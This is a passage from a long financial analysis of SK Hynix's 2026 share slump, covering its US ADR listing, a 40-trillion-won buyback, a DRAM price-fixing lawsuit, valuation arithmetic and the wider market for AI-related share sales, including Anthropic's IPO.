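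Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after President Trump urged it to (Peck, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia's shares rose by 31% that day and SK Hynix's ADR by 20%. Other chip shares gained less. Before the market opened, Micron was up about 5% and SK Hynix about 9% (Business Today, *'I am honoured to return to NVIDIA'*), so Huang's absence had probably lowered SK Hynix's share price more than Micron's.

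On 16 November, while Huang was away, the Seoul share fell by 6.7%. IBTimes Australia's *SK Hynix ADR Tumbles 5.5%* also mentions a court ruling in a price-fixing case and a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that cut forecasts for global spending on AI chips. It lists delays to US export licences for equipment bound for SK Hynix's NAND plants in China, and competition in ordinary DRAM from the Chinese maker CXMT. These last two problems could hurt profits over several years, but neither seems to have been news that day, so they are weak explanations for the fall.

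The drop on 20 November had even less to do with SK Hynix. *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Seoul share fell 5.9%, while Taiwan's main index fell 6.2% and Japan's 4.7%. Investors were worried about the returns on AI investment. Korean media also pointed to rising interest rates, possible new US limits on chip sales to China, and money moving out of Asian chip shares into Anthropic, an AI company that had just listed in the United States.

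The sell-off continued after Huang's return. AktienCheck's *SK hynix Aktie: Zinserhöhung in Seoul* (2026) reports that the Seoul share fell 11.05% to about 1.03 million won two days later, on 25 November, after a fall in American AI shares and warnings of weaker demand for memory. Samsung lost 9.9%. By then, doubts about the memory boom were a bigger problem than Nvidia's leadership.

The price recovered 30% over the next six trading days. SK Hynix doubled its daily buyback orders, and a market stabilisation fund set up by the Korean state collected its first 1.08 trillion won, according to AktienCheck's *SK hynix Aktie: Sechster Gewinntag in Folge* (2026). Foreign investors also returned, putting $4.57 billion into Korean shares from 27 November to 2 December, nearly 80% of it into Samsung and SK Hynix.

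On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was almost 20% short of its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter. SK Hynix fell 6.3% in Seoul that day. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, while it planned to spend around $750 billion on computing power through 2030, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI's seven-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns* (2026). The ADR also fell, which Edaily's *SK하이닉스, 하락…美 반도체 공장 건설 철회 소식* (2026) attributed partly to news of a cancelled plan for a US chip factory. But the factory news probably added little, because the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 6.4% that day, slightly more than the ADR had lost by midday.

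### The price-fixing suit

Seventeen consumers and small businesses sued SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in California on 25 June, the day SK Hynix's Seoul shares reached a record intraday price of 2,987,000 won. They accuse the three companies of conspiring since October 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026).

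The plaintiffs rely on a pattern of similar decisions. All three makers cut production between October 2022 and April 2023 and then moved capacity to HBM. They announced within three months of each other that they would wind down DDR4, an older type of DRAM. The plaintiffs also say that the makers refused long-term contracts for conventional DRAM while signing them for HBM, and that they did not add enough capacity even when prices had risen by as much as 500% in a year.

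The companies reply that each acted in its own interest, and that three large makers who see the same prices and demand can be expected to make similar choices without an agreement. They also called the case a repeat of an earlier one about supply in 2016–2018, whose dismissal an appeals court had upheld in 2022. Judge Wise disagreed. The companies had said that competitors in such a market watch each other like hawks, and Wise answered that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*.

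The ruling means only that the allegations are plausible enough to proceed. The companies must answer the complaint by 7 December, and the first case conference is on 12 January 2027. Much of SK Hynix's alleged conduct also has an innocent explanation. The company made a heavy loss in 2023, which is reason enough to cut production, and HBM sold for several times the price of ordinary DRAM. The suit still matters to shareholders because conventional DRAM has been a large source of recent profits. If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, the companies could face damages, and competition might bring prices down sooner.

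### What changed in the business and what changed in expectations

| | Around the time of the sale | Autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue (trillion won) | 52.6 (first quarter) | 104.6 (third quarter) | +99% |
| Quarterly operating profit (trillion won) | 37.6 (first quarter) | 83.3 (third quarter) | +122% |
| Net cash (trillion won) | 35 (end of March) | 99 (end of September) | +64 trillion |
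| Expected profit per share, next twelve months (won) | about 397,000 (9 July) | about 520,000 (20 November) | +31% |
| Seoul share (won) | 2,186,000 (9 July) | 1,113,000 (20 November) | −49% |
| Forward earnings multiple | 5.5 (9 July) | 2.14 (20 November) | −61% |

The expected profits in the table are the share price divided by the forward earnings multiple. The two multiples are from different data providers, so the 31% is approximate, but analysts clearly raised their profit forecasts while the share price halved. The price therefore fell entirely because investors paid less for each won of expected profit, and the multiple fell by a larger proportion than the price.

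The increase in net cash overstates what the business earned because it includes the roughly 40 trillion won from the ADR sale, but the company had already spent part of that on share buybacks by the end of September.

SK Hynix also has more of its future sales under contract. Long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company says its DRAM and HBM capacity is practically sold out until 2029, and it expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

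Demand for chips showed no sign of weakening in November, when the share price was at its lowest. Korean chip exports reached a record $62.98 billion that month, according to *SK Hynix-Aktie +3,6%* (2026). According to finanzen.at's *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Uneinheitlich* (2026), total Korean exports were twice as high as a year earlier, mainly because of chips for AI.

By December, each dollar of sales brought in about 12% fewer won than in July. Many of SK Hynix's costs are in won, so the stronger won reduced its margins, but the effect was far too small to explain why its share price halved.

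Higher interest rates would lower the share price even if nobody changed their view of SK Hynix. When safe bonds pay more, investors want a higher return from a risky share, so they will pay less for it. The Bank of Korea raised its main rate to 3.25% on 26 November, and the ten-year US government bond yielded about 5% in early December, according to SBS's *뉴욕증시 일제히 하락…엔비디아·오픈AI '겹악재'*.

### How a share can cost two years' profit

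A multiple of 2.14 means that the share price equals two years and two months of profit at the forecast level. The multiple was the lowest on record for SK Hynix. The forecast profit for the whole company is roughly 370 trillion won a year.

A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so a price this low makes sense only if investors expect profits to fall a long way or do not believe the forecast. To estimate roughly how far, suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year and the company pays out everything it earns. If it earned 520,000 won per share every year forever, the share would be worth ten times that, or 5.2 million won.

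Now suppose that it earns 520,000 won in the first year and a smaller amount, X, in every later year. The price of 20 November then gives the value of X:

1,113,000 = (520,000 + X ÷ 0.10) ÷ 1.10

X is about 70,000 won, 86% less than in the first year. For the whole company, that is around 50 trillion won a year, slightly more than its 2025 net profit of 42.9 trillion, which was a record at the time. The November price was therefore about right for someone who expected one more extraordinary year and then a lasting return to roughly the profits of 2025.

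The result depends on the assumptions. An investor who wants 15% a year because the share is so volatile would be assuming a fall of 78%. SK Hynix can't pay out everything it earns because it has to build plants, which makes the low price a little easier to understand. On 4 December the Seoul share cost about 2.4 times the same forecast, and the ADR, with its premium, about 3.4 times.

Memory makers' shares normally trade at low multiples at the top of a boom, and they can rise in a year of heavy losses, as SK Hynix's did in 2023.

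### How long the profits may last

The main reason to expect a fall is new supply. Morningstar analyst Jing Jie Yu said in July that makers could raise prices so much only because of "such deep undersupply". Yu expected new plants to come into use in 2027 and 2028 and said this would lead to "a cycle turn". SK Hynix is building some of those plants with money from the share sale, and CXMT is adding to the supply of ordinary DRAM.

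Profits could fall quickly, because SK Hynix's costs are now small compared with its prices. In the third quarter it spent about 21 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion. If prices halved and it sold the same number of chips at the same cost, revenue would fall to 52 trillion and operating profit to 31 trillion, a drop of 63%. That would only return revenue to its level in the first quarter of 2026.

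Demand is uncertain too. OpenAI's planned spending on computing power is fifteen times its annual revenue, so the company can pay for all of it only if its revenue grows very fast or investors keep funding it. Other AI companies may do better, and SK Hynix would sell just as many chips if Anthropic's growth made up for a slowdown at OpenAI. But if investors became less willing to fund AI companies generally, orders for memory would fall just as the new plants opened.

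Long-term contracts are the best argument that this cycle will be different. In earlier booms, memory makers could lose orders within months. Now SK Hynix has customers for more than half of its output in 2027 and 2028, when Yu expects the cycle to turn. But the contracts protect its profits only if they fix prices as well as quantities and customers can honor them. The company's forecast of a shortage through 2030 deserves less weight, because the company clearly benefits if customers and shareholders believe it.

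Most analysts side with the company. Their average target was $247.80 per ADR in early December, 87% above the market price, and the individual targets listed in MarketBeat's *SK hynix (NASDAQ:SKHY) Stock Jumps 6.9%* ranged from $154 to $400. A Korean broker kept a target of 3 million won for the Seoul share and thought the share too cheap even in a pessimistic scenario, according to AktienCheck's *SK hynix Aktie: 63 Prozent unter dem Hoch* (2026). These targets are weak evidence, because in June brokers set targets of 4.2 million to 5 million won for a share that now costs 1.25 million.

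Profits will very probably fall at some point, since margins of 80% attract new supply and no previous boom in the industry has lasted. It is less clear that they will fall as soon as the November price implied. On 20 November, the company's net cash equalled about an eighth of its market value. If it earned only half of the forecast profit in each of the next two years, those earnings and the cash together would equal about 60% of that market value.

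## The August share buyback and who gained from the sale

SK Hynix sold 17.79 million new shares for about 40 trillion won in July. By 21 October it had spent the same amount buying back 23.69 million of its Seoul shares, paying a quarter less per share than it had received. Cancelling them would leave it with 5.9 million fewer shares than before the listing and nearly as much cash as if it had done neither deal. Shareholders who kept their shares gained from the two deals together, but they lost far more when AI stocks fell.

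### The buyback and the new payout policy

The board approved the buyback on 19 August. SK Hynix planned to buy about 24.07 million shares on the Korean market by 19 November and cancel them all. It calculated that number by dividing 40 trillion won by the 18 August closing price of 1,662,000 won. SK hynix (2026) called the cancellation the largest ever by a listed South Korean company. ADRs cost about 40% more than Seoul shares on the day of the approval, so the same money would have bought about 29% fewer shares in the form of ADRs.

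The company also promised shareholders more than half of its free cash flow for 2025 to 2027. Free cash flow is the cash left from running the business after spending on plants and equipment. In November 2024, the company had promised up to half. It also said then that it would consider paying early if cash flow rose sharply, according to ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스 "주당 고정배당금 25% 상향...연간투자, 매출比 30%* (2024).

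SK Hynix's free cash flow was 24.8 trillion won in 2025, and brokers expected 146 trillion in 2026 and 240 trillion in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to buy back $28.6 bil. worth of shares* (2026). Half of the three-year total would be about 205 trillion won, five times the August buyback.

On 28 October SK Hynix said its total shareholder payout for 2026 would be about 100 trillion won, seven times the 14.3 trillion of 2025. At least 30 trillion would be dividends and at least 60 trillion buybacks. Half of the third-quarter dividend of 20,000 won per share came from higher profits and half from selling Kioxia shares, according to Segye Ilbo's *SK하이닉스, 주당 2만 원 현금배당…연간 총 100조 원 푼다* (2026). If the forecasts are right and the 2025 payments count, the company would owe shareholders at least about 91 trillion won more for 2027.

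A second buyback, of 20 trillion won, began on 29 October and runs until 28 January 2027. SK Hynix will cancel only half of those shares and use the rest to pay employees, Nam reports. On 27 November, when the share price was 1.11 million won, the company doubled its daily buy orders from about 350,000 shares to 700,000, according to Segye Ilbo's *SK하이닉스, 자사주 일일 매수 주문량 2배로 늘린다*.

### Why the company acted in August

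SK Hynix said its share price did not fully reflect its competitiveness, cash generation and growth prospects. It was also under pressure from investors, who had expected a payout plan with the second-quarter results on 29 July and were disappointed when none came. On the day of the announcement, the Seoul share fell 9.75% before the market closed, then recovered almost 10% in after-hours trading.

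SK Hynix was silent in July because its legal obligations restricted what new information it could publish, according to Segye Ilbo's *SK하이닉스, 40조 자사주 전량 소각 결단… 주주환원 기준 ‘50% 이상’으로 대폭 상향*. The restriction came from a rule that dealers had to give buyers of the ADRs a copy of the prospectus for 25 days after its date. That period ended in early August. The same month, the American memory maker Sandisk added $14 billion to its buyback programme. Micron had also said it would return spare cash to shareholders, and demands on Korean chipmakers grew, according to 민's *SK하이닉스 40조 자사주 소각 ‘국내 최대’… 주주환원 새 역사* (2026).

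Analysts also saw the buyback as partly an attempt to appease Korean retail investors, who were upset that SK Hynix had listed new shares instead of treasury shares, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix moves to calm market with US$29 billion share buyback*.

### The complaint about dilution

Issuing new shares dilutes a company's existing shareholders, meaning each owns a smaller percentage of it. At the annual meeting in March, a shareholder objected that a company with so much cash had no need to dilute its shareholders, 서 reported. Kwak, the chief executive, replied that SK Hynix had to invest and build up cash at the same time.

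The Korea Corporate Governance Forum made the same objection that day, citing a forecast by Mirae Asset Securities that SK Hynix would have 672 trillion won of free cash flow in 2026–2028, after all its investment. According to 서, the forum called the sale a test of Korea's revised Commercial Act, which requires directors to act in shareholders' interests. It wanted the board to compare the alternatives and publish its reasons.

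In its June filing, SK Hynix replied that the sale would reduce each shareholder's stake by at most 2.44% and earnings per share by about 2.5%. 서 reported that the company also argued that arbitrage between the ADRs and the Seoul shares could raise the Seoul price. The arbitrage argument was weak because the company's cap on ADRs blocked the most useful kind of arbitrage.

The sale left existing holders with a smaller percentage of a company that had more cash, so their stakes were not necessarily worth less. Existing holders lose from such a sale only if the buyers pay less than the shares are worth. The buyers paid slightly more than the Seoul price, and SK hynix estimated in the July prospectus that net tangible assets per share would rise from about $147 to $182.

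The forum's objection was therefore much stronger in March than in July. At the late-March share price of about 995,000 won, the company was valued at 709 trillion won, barely more than the free cash flow Mirae Asset expected over three years. If that forecast was right, selling shares at that price would have been very expensive. At the July offer price, the company was valued at about 1,600 trillion won, and the forecast cash flow equalled only 42% of that.

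In hindsight, SK Hynix would have done even better to buy shares first and then list them. At the March price, 17.79 million shares would have cost it about 18 trillion won, and it would have sold them in July for 40 trillion. Its purchases would have raised the price somewhat, though.

### The arithmetic

| | Shares (million) | Average price (won) | Total (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July sale | 17.79 | about 2,250,000 | 40.0 (39.5 after fees) |
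| Buyback as planned | 24.07 | 1,662,000 | 40.0 |
| Buyback as carried out | 23.69 | 1,688,426 | 40.0 |

SK Hynix finished the buyback on 21 October, four weeks early, after buying 23,693,272 shares (서, *SK하이닉스, 내달 5일 자사주 40조 태운다…추가 환원 주목*). This was slightly fewer than planned because the average price was 1.6% above the August estimate. The company scheduled 5 November as the date to cancel the shares.

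- Before the sale: 712,702,365 shares
- After the sale: 730,492,365
- After the planned buyback: about 706,420,000
- After the actual buyback: 706,799,093

The cancellation seems to have gone ahead. MarketBeat's market value for 4 December, divided by the ADR price, implies about 706.7 million shares outstanding. A shareholder who owned 1% of SK Hynix before the listing therefore owned 0.976% after it and 1.008% after the cancellation.

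The company spent only about 0.5 trillion won more on the buyback than it had received from the sale after fees, and it ended up with 5.9 million fewer shares outstanding than before the sale. Buying back just the 17.79 million shares it had sold would have cost 30 trillion won at the average buyback price, leaving a profit of 9.5 trillion won.

That profit depends on SK Hynix having changed its dollars into won in July. By 19 August the won had risen about 7%, so the same dollars were worth only 36.7 trillion won. If the company had waited until then, the profit would have been nearer 6.7 trillion won.

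### Who gained and who lost

| Party | Position on 4 December | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Holders who kept their Seoul shares | Down 43% since 9 July | The fall would have happened without the sale |
| Buyers at the offer price | Down $16.68 per ADR (11%) | They still hold, and the ADR premium stays near 40% |
| Buyers at the close on 10 July | Down $35.69 per ADR (21%) | Same |
| Buyers at the close on 14 July | Down $61.60 per ADR (32%) | Same |
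| SK Square | Stake up from 20.5% to 20.7% | It kept all its shares |
| The banks | $257.5 million in fees | No losses from trading the ADRs |
| SK Hynix | 5.9 million fewer shares for 0.5 trillion won | It converted its dollars in July |

Holders who kept their Seoul shares lost 933,000 won per share between 9 July and 4 December, not counting the dividend of 20,000 won. The sale itself benefited them, because the company received 17.2 trillion won more for the 17.79 million new shares than the 22.3 trillion won they were worth at the 4 December price.

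The buyback cancelled out more than half of that gain. SK Hynix paid 40 trillion won for shares that would have cost 29.7 trillion on 4 December, and the extra 10.3 trillion went to investors who sold their Seoul shares between August and October. The net gain was 6.9 trillion, or about 9,800 won for each remaining share, which is roughly 1% of what the share had lost.

This calculation assumes that the two deals did not affect the Seoul price. Some investors may have moved from the Seoul shares into the ADRs in July, which would have pushed the Seoul price down. The company's purchases probably supported the price in the autumn. Neither effect is easy to measure.

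Buyers at the offer price had a good opportunity to sell at a profit. The ADR was 2.5% below its offer price on 27 October after losing 21% that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is SKHY Stock Surging Over 6% In Overnight Trading?* (2026). It must therefore have traded at about $184 at the end of September, 23% above the offer price. If all these buyers had held until 4 December, they would have lost about $3 billion in total. Without the ADR premium, they would have lost $9.7 billion.

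Investors who bought in the first days did worst, and part of their loss was profit for the investors who sold to them. A fund that received ADRs in the sale and sold them at the close on 14 July made $44.92 on each, or 30%, in three trading days. SK Hynix received nothing from these later trades.

SK Square's 146.1 million shares fell in value by about 136 trillion won, but its control of SK Hynix became more secure without SK Square spending anything. The July sale had used up SK Hynix's room to issue shares under the 20% rule. The cancellation restored it, and SK Hynix could now issue 23.7 million new shares, a third more than it sold in July. The third-quarter dividend brings SK Square 2.9 trillion won, more than twice the cash it held at the end of 2025.

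The banks earned their fee regardless of how the share price moved afterwards. Citibank can also collect up to $8.9 million in fees each time it passes on a dividend.

The July listing and the August buyback nearly cancelled out in cash for SK Hynix, so the money raised in July boosted its reserves only briefly. But the business was earning enough to make up for this. Net cash stood at 98.7 trillion won at the end of September, according to SK hynix (2026), almost at Kwak's target of 100 trillion.

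### Whether SK Hynix planned to sell dear and buy cheap

Some of the evidence suggests that SK Hynix planned the sale and the buyback together. It sold after its share price had risen about sevenfold in a year, and it did not urgently need the money. In its June filing, before it had sold the new shares, the company said it would consider buybacks and settle on a plan within the year. The August buyback was also almost exactly as large as the sale.

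Research on share sales makes opportunism plausible. In *The equity share in new issues and aggregate stock returns* (2000), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler found that between 1928 and 1997, American companies raised a higher proportion of their new money from shares, rather than debt, just before periods of low stock-market returns. In *Market timing and capital structure* (2002), they argued that companies tend to issue shares when their market value is high and buy them back when it is low, and that this affects their finances for many years.

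Many companies that sell shares need the cash. Harry DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and René Stulz estimated in *Seasoned equity offerings, market timing, and the corporate lifecycle* (2010) that about 63% of the American issuers they studied would have run out of money by the following year without the proceeds. SK Hynix was not at risk of running out, so a high share price is a more likely motive for its sale.

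Paul Schultz showed in *Pseudo market timing and the long-run underperformance of IPOs* (2003) that a high price may encourage a company to sell shares even if its managers can't tell when the price will fall. If more companies sell as prices rise, many sales will come shortly before a peak, even though nobody saw the peak coming. The pattern that Baker and Wurgler found therefore doesn't prove that managers can predict prices.

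The history of the listing fits Schultz's account better than it fits a plan to profit from a fall in the share price. SK Hynix was already aiming to list in the second half of the year in March, when its Seoul shares cost less than half the later offer price, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *SK하이닉스, 올해 하반기 ADR 상장 추진…“순현금 100조원 확보 목표*. If the company had sold its new shares at the March price and bought the same number back at the autumn average, it would have lost about 12 trillion won.

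SK Hynix also had other reasons for both deals. It had factories to pay for and wanted a larger cash reserve. By August, almost two years after it promised to return free cash flow to shareholders, they were demanding money, and a buyback larger than the sale was an obvious answer to the complaint about dilution.

The company's timing was not especially good either. It sold after its Seoul shares had fallen by a quarter from their June record, and it finished the buyback before the November sell-off. At the price of 27 November, the same 40 trillion won would have bought about 36 million shares, 50% more than it got. SK Hynix probably went ahead with such a large sale partly because the price was high, but it could not have known it would be able to buy shares back for less.

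## What the sale showed about investors' appetite for AI stocks

SK Hynix sold $26.5 billion of new shares in July, although its share price in Seoul had fallen by a quarter in the previous two weeks. The press had called the sale a test of faith in the AI boom, and by the usual measures it went well. But it was a poor guide to later sales. Over the next three months, one data-centre company sold its shares below the planned price range, and at least five other companies linked to AI delayed or dropped their sales. In November, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, raised $81.3 billion at a price above its range, while SK Hynix's shares were falling in Seoul.

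### The forecasts of July

On the day of the debut, a Reuters report carried by CNA called it a key test of whether investors still believed the AI boom would last. Samsung, Micron, Sandisk and Western Digital had each lost more than a tenth of their value in recent weeks, according to Morningstar. Investors had also begun to ask whether the big technology companies would earn enough from AI to justify their spending on it. BofA Securities expected that spending to approach $1.5 trillion worldwide by 2027, after growing 40% to 50% in a year. If the technology companies cut that spending, SK Hynix would soon lose orders.

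A sale of new shares is a harder test of investors' appetite than ordinary trading, because investors must put new money into the company instead of buying shares from one another. SK Hynix needed $26.5 billion from them. *Memory chip giant SK Hynix jumps nearly 13% in Wall Street debut* (Troise, 2026) reports that 48 companies raised $104.8 billion in US IPOs in the whole second quarter. SpaceX accounted for $75 billion of that, so the other 47 together raised $29.8 billion, only slightly more than SK Hynix raised in a day.

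Thomas Hayes of Great Hill Capital called global semiconductors "the most crowded trade in the world". In a crowded trade, so many investors already own the shares that few new buyers are left, and the price can drop quickly if many owners try to sell at once. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of the investment analysis platform Reflexivity, expected SK Hynix to complete its deal but thought later companies might face a tougher, more selective market. Dan Coatsworth of the British investment platform AJ Bell was more hopeful, telling Reuters that the strong demand implied the rally in memory chips had paused rather than peaked.

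Nick Einhorn, director of research at Renaissance Capital, thought the reception was a good sign for later AI-related share sales, such as that of Csquare, a data-centre company due to list the following week. According to Financial News' *"Move aside, Micron!"... SK hynix takes over Nasdaq* (2026), Nasdaq's president, Nelson Griggs, saw considerable momentum behind ADR listings, though Nasdaq earns fees from them.

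### What an order book can show

Investors ordered more than seven times as many ADRs as SK Hynix was selling, but many had probably inflated their orders. If every fund asked for seven times what it wanted, real demand only just covered the sale. A large order book still shows that investors expected the sale to be popular, because a fund that inflates its order for an unpopular share may receive everything it ordered.

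Francesca Cornelli and David Goldreich studied bids in international share sales in *Bookbuilding: How Informative Is the Order Book?* (2003). Some investors ask only for a number of shares, while others also name the highest price they will pay. Cornelli and Goldreich found that bids with a price limit, especially those from large and frequent bidders, had the most influence on the final price. The ratio of orders to shares had a smaller effect, but a higher ratio was associated with a higher price on the first day of trading, as happened with SK Hynix.

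The banks have not published how many ADRs investors would have bought at $155 or $160, which is the most useful information in SK Hynix's order book. The first-day close of $168.01 suggests that demand at those prices was good, but it doesn't show that investors would have bought all 177.9 million ADRs at such a price.

A high ratio of orders to shares on offer does not guarantee that a sale will go ahead. In September, the smart ring maker Oura had orders for about four times the shares on offer but postponed its sale on the day it was due to set the price, according to Huxiu's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026). Mint's *Wall Street's hopes for a blockbuster IPO season are starting to fade* (2026) reported that potential investors had told the company its valuation of about $15.6 billion was too high. Both accounts can be true if many of the orders were for a lower price or came from undecided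 funds.

### The offer price, the first day and the months after

The 3% premium over the Seoul price is better evidence of demand than the order book, because buyers actually paid it. But they expected ADRs to be scarce, which gave them a reason to pay extra even if they were lukewarm about the company. The Seoul price had also fallen before the sale, so it already reflected some of their doubts about AI spending.

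The ADR rose 12.8% on its first day. Einhorn called such a gain strong for a company that already trades elsewhere, since these listings tend to open roughly flat. A gain of that size would be unremarkable for an ordinary IPO. Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter found in *Why Has IPO Underpricing Changed Over Time?* (2004) that the average first-day gain in the United States was 7% in the 1980s, almost 15% from 1990 to 1998 and 65% in the internet bubble of 1999 and 2000.

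Almost all of SK Hynix's first-day gain came from the ADR's premium over the Seoul share, which widened from 3% to roughly 16%. The Seoul share barely moved that day. Investors in New York were bidding up a scarce security rather than reassessing the company's value.

CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, is a more extreme example. It raised 57.92 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) in Shanghai in July, and its shares rose 466% on their first day (Ma and Tao, 2026, *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO*). Dünya's *İlk işlem gününde yüzde 470 yükselen hisse* (2026) reported that only 6.73% of the company's shares could trade at first, and that private investors had ordered 244 times as many shares as were set aside for online buyers. Trading in those shares put the value of the whole company at 3.28 trillion yuan, but investors probably would not have bought the rest at that price.

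SK Hynix's ADRs represent only about 2.4% of the company. Their price can stay high only if enthusiasts are willing to hold roughly $25 billion of them. The other 97.6% of the company is priced in Seoul, so the Seoul price is a better measure of what investors in general think of SK Hynix. In mid-November the ADR cost almost 50% more than the underlying shares, even though foreign investors were selling heavily in Seoul.

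The ADR quickly lost its early gain and closed at $143.02 on 27 July, below the offer price, according to The Standard's *Korean chip stocks tumble with SK Hynix below US listing price* (2026). By 4 December it was 11% below the offer price and the Seoul share had fallen by 43%. These falls show that investors changed their minds, but the July buyers may still have been as keen as they appeared, because much of the bad news, including higher interest rates and the turmoil at Nvidia, came after the sale.

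Companies that sell shares have often disappointed investors in the following years. In *The New Issues Puzzle* (1995), Loughran and Ritter followed American companies that sold shares between 1970 and 1990. Over the next five years, companies that had just gone public returned an average of 5% a year, and those already listed returned 7%. To end up with the same wealth, an investor would have needed to put 44% more into the sellers than into other companies of similar size. SK Hynix's first five months fit this pattern, but the study measured returns over five years, and memory-chip shares can double or halve within a year.

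### The sales that followed

| Company | Date (2026) | Amount sought | Amount raised | Price and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csquare, data centres | 15 July | $1.15–1.35 billion | $1.05 billion | $21, below the range of $23–27; down 1.6% on the first day |
| SB Energy, data centres and power | September | – | nothing | Delayed |
| Holtec, nuclear reactors | September | – | nothing | Withdrawn |
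| Oura, smart rings | 29 September | up to $2.2 billion | nothing | Postponed |
| Firmus, data centres | 9 October | about $5 billion | nothing | Withdrawn |
| AirTrunk, data-centre trust | 13 October | about $1.5 billion | nothing | Paused |
| Anthropic, AI models | 18 November | $58–64 billion | $81.3 billion | $83, above the range of $70–78; at $126 on 4 December |

The first test of Einhorn's forecast came within a week, when Csquare sold 50 million shares at $21. The Real Deal's *Brookfield-backed CSquare's IPO missed target by $300M* (2026) measures the shortfall from the top of the planned price range. Measured from the bottom, it was $100 million. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX blamed Csquare's heavy debt and continuing losses and described the market as selective rather than closed, according to CNA's *Brookfield-backed Csquare valued at $3.2 billion in NYSE debut*. Csquare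 (2026) said it planned to use the money to repay debt. SK Hynix had record profits and more cash than borrowings, so its success was never likely to help Csquare much.

The market for new listings weakened in September. At the end of June, shares of companies that had gone public in the United States in 2026 stood 24% above their offer prices on average. By 29 September the average gain was less than 1%, according to Dealogic data that Mint cites. Funds that had bought new shares for a quick profit now had little reason to, and some were saving their cash for Anthropic.

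Investors were still willing to fund AI, but on terms that gave them more in return for the risk. SB Energy, a data-centre and power company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, delayed its listing after investors objected to the valuation. *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) reported healthy demand that same month for a high-yield SoftBank bond that would help pay for the company's investment in OpenAI. SoftBank had to promise as much as 9.75% a year on part of that debt, according to The Straits Times' *'Brutal session' for chip stocks shows AI trade is turning*.

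Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator, wanted a valuation of 44 billion Australian dollars. Nvidia was a shareholder, and OpenAI and Meta were customers, but Firmus was running only 42 megawatts of capacity, less than 5% of its target, Huxiu reported. Its valuation had risen about 23-fold in a year. The company considered cutting its offer price by a quarter, from 11 to 8.25 Australian dollars, but still could not find enough buyers.

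An inflated valuation can't explain every failure. AirTrunk, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, is a much more mature business than Firmus, with customers committed to more than 800 megawatts. But it paused the Singapore listing of a property trust four days after Firmus withdrew. The US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, and data centres financed largely with debt lose value when borrowing costs rise. Two of the other companies, Oura and Holtec, have only a loose connection to AI. Oura earns about 80% of its revenue from selling hardware, and Holtec builds nuclear reactors.

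OpenAI's delayed listing is also weak evidence that investors had lost interest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, saying more work on safety was needed, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026). OpenAI had been considering a delay since June, and it continued to raise money privately.

Large technology companies could still ask shareholders for tens of billions of dollars. On 26 October Meta said it planned to raise up to $95 billion, starting with about $35 billion of common and preferred stock, after its AI spending had exceeded the cash its business brought in. Its shares fell by only about 1.4% that morning, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Earlier in the year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had increased its own share offerings to $84.75 billion.

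### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's sale in November was about three times as large as SK Hynix's. Anthropic increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). It also priced them above the planned range, so the public offering raised about a quarter more than the original maximum. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

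Orders for Anthropic's IPO came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, almost the same ratio as for SK Hynix (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share* (2026)). The banks gave priority to existing backers, and about half of the institutions that placed orders received nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Some of the unmet demand was evidently real, since buyers pushed the opening price to $111.50, above the $83 offer price.

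The price looks less impressive beside investors' earlier expectations. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that they lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue to staff and others. This beat the range Anthropic had set when investors were nervous, but fell short of the early October valuation.

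Trading since then shows that how strong investors' appetite looks depends heavily on the date. Anthropic closed 17% above its offer price on the first day. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that the shares touched $73.85, 11% below the offer price, on 25 November, their fifth day of trading, and had reached $126, 52% above it, by 4 December. Some existing holders become free to sell on 15 December, which will test demand again.

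Sette's forecast has held up best. Investors were selective after July, rejecting several data-centre companies but welcoming Anthropic. Einhorn was wrong about Csquare but right, four months later, about the largest AI listing. Coatsworth's pause has been long for SK Hynix, whose Seoul shares have not returned to their June record even though its profits kept growing. Hayes's description of a crowded trade fits the sudden falls of July and November, but it did not include a date for them, and a trade can stay crowded for years.

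### Whether money moved from chip shares to Anthropic

Some investors saw the contrast between Anthropic and the chip makers as the start of a new phase. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors said the market might be moving on from investing in computing power at any cost and starting to value what AI companies do with it (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026)). Brad Gerstner said his firm, Altimeter Capital, had cut its holdings in AI infrastructure companies (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). Altimeter was an early investor in Anthropic, so Gerstner had an interest in recommending it.

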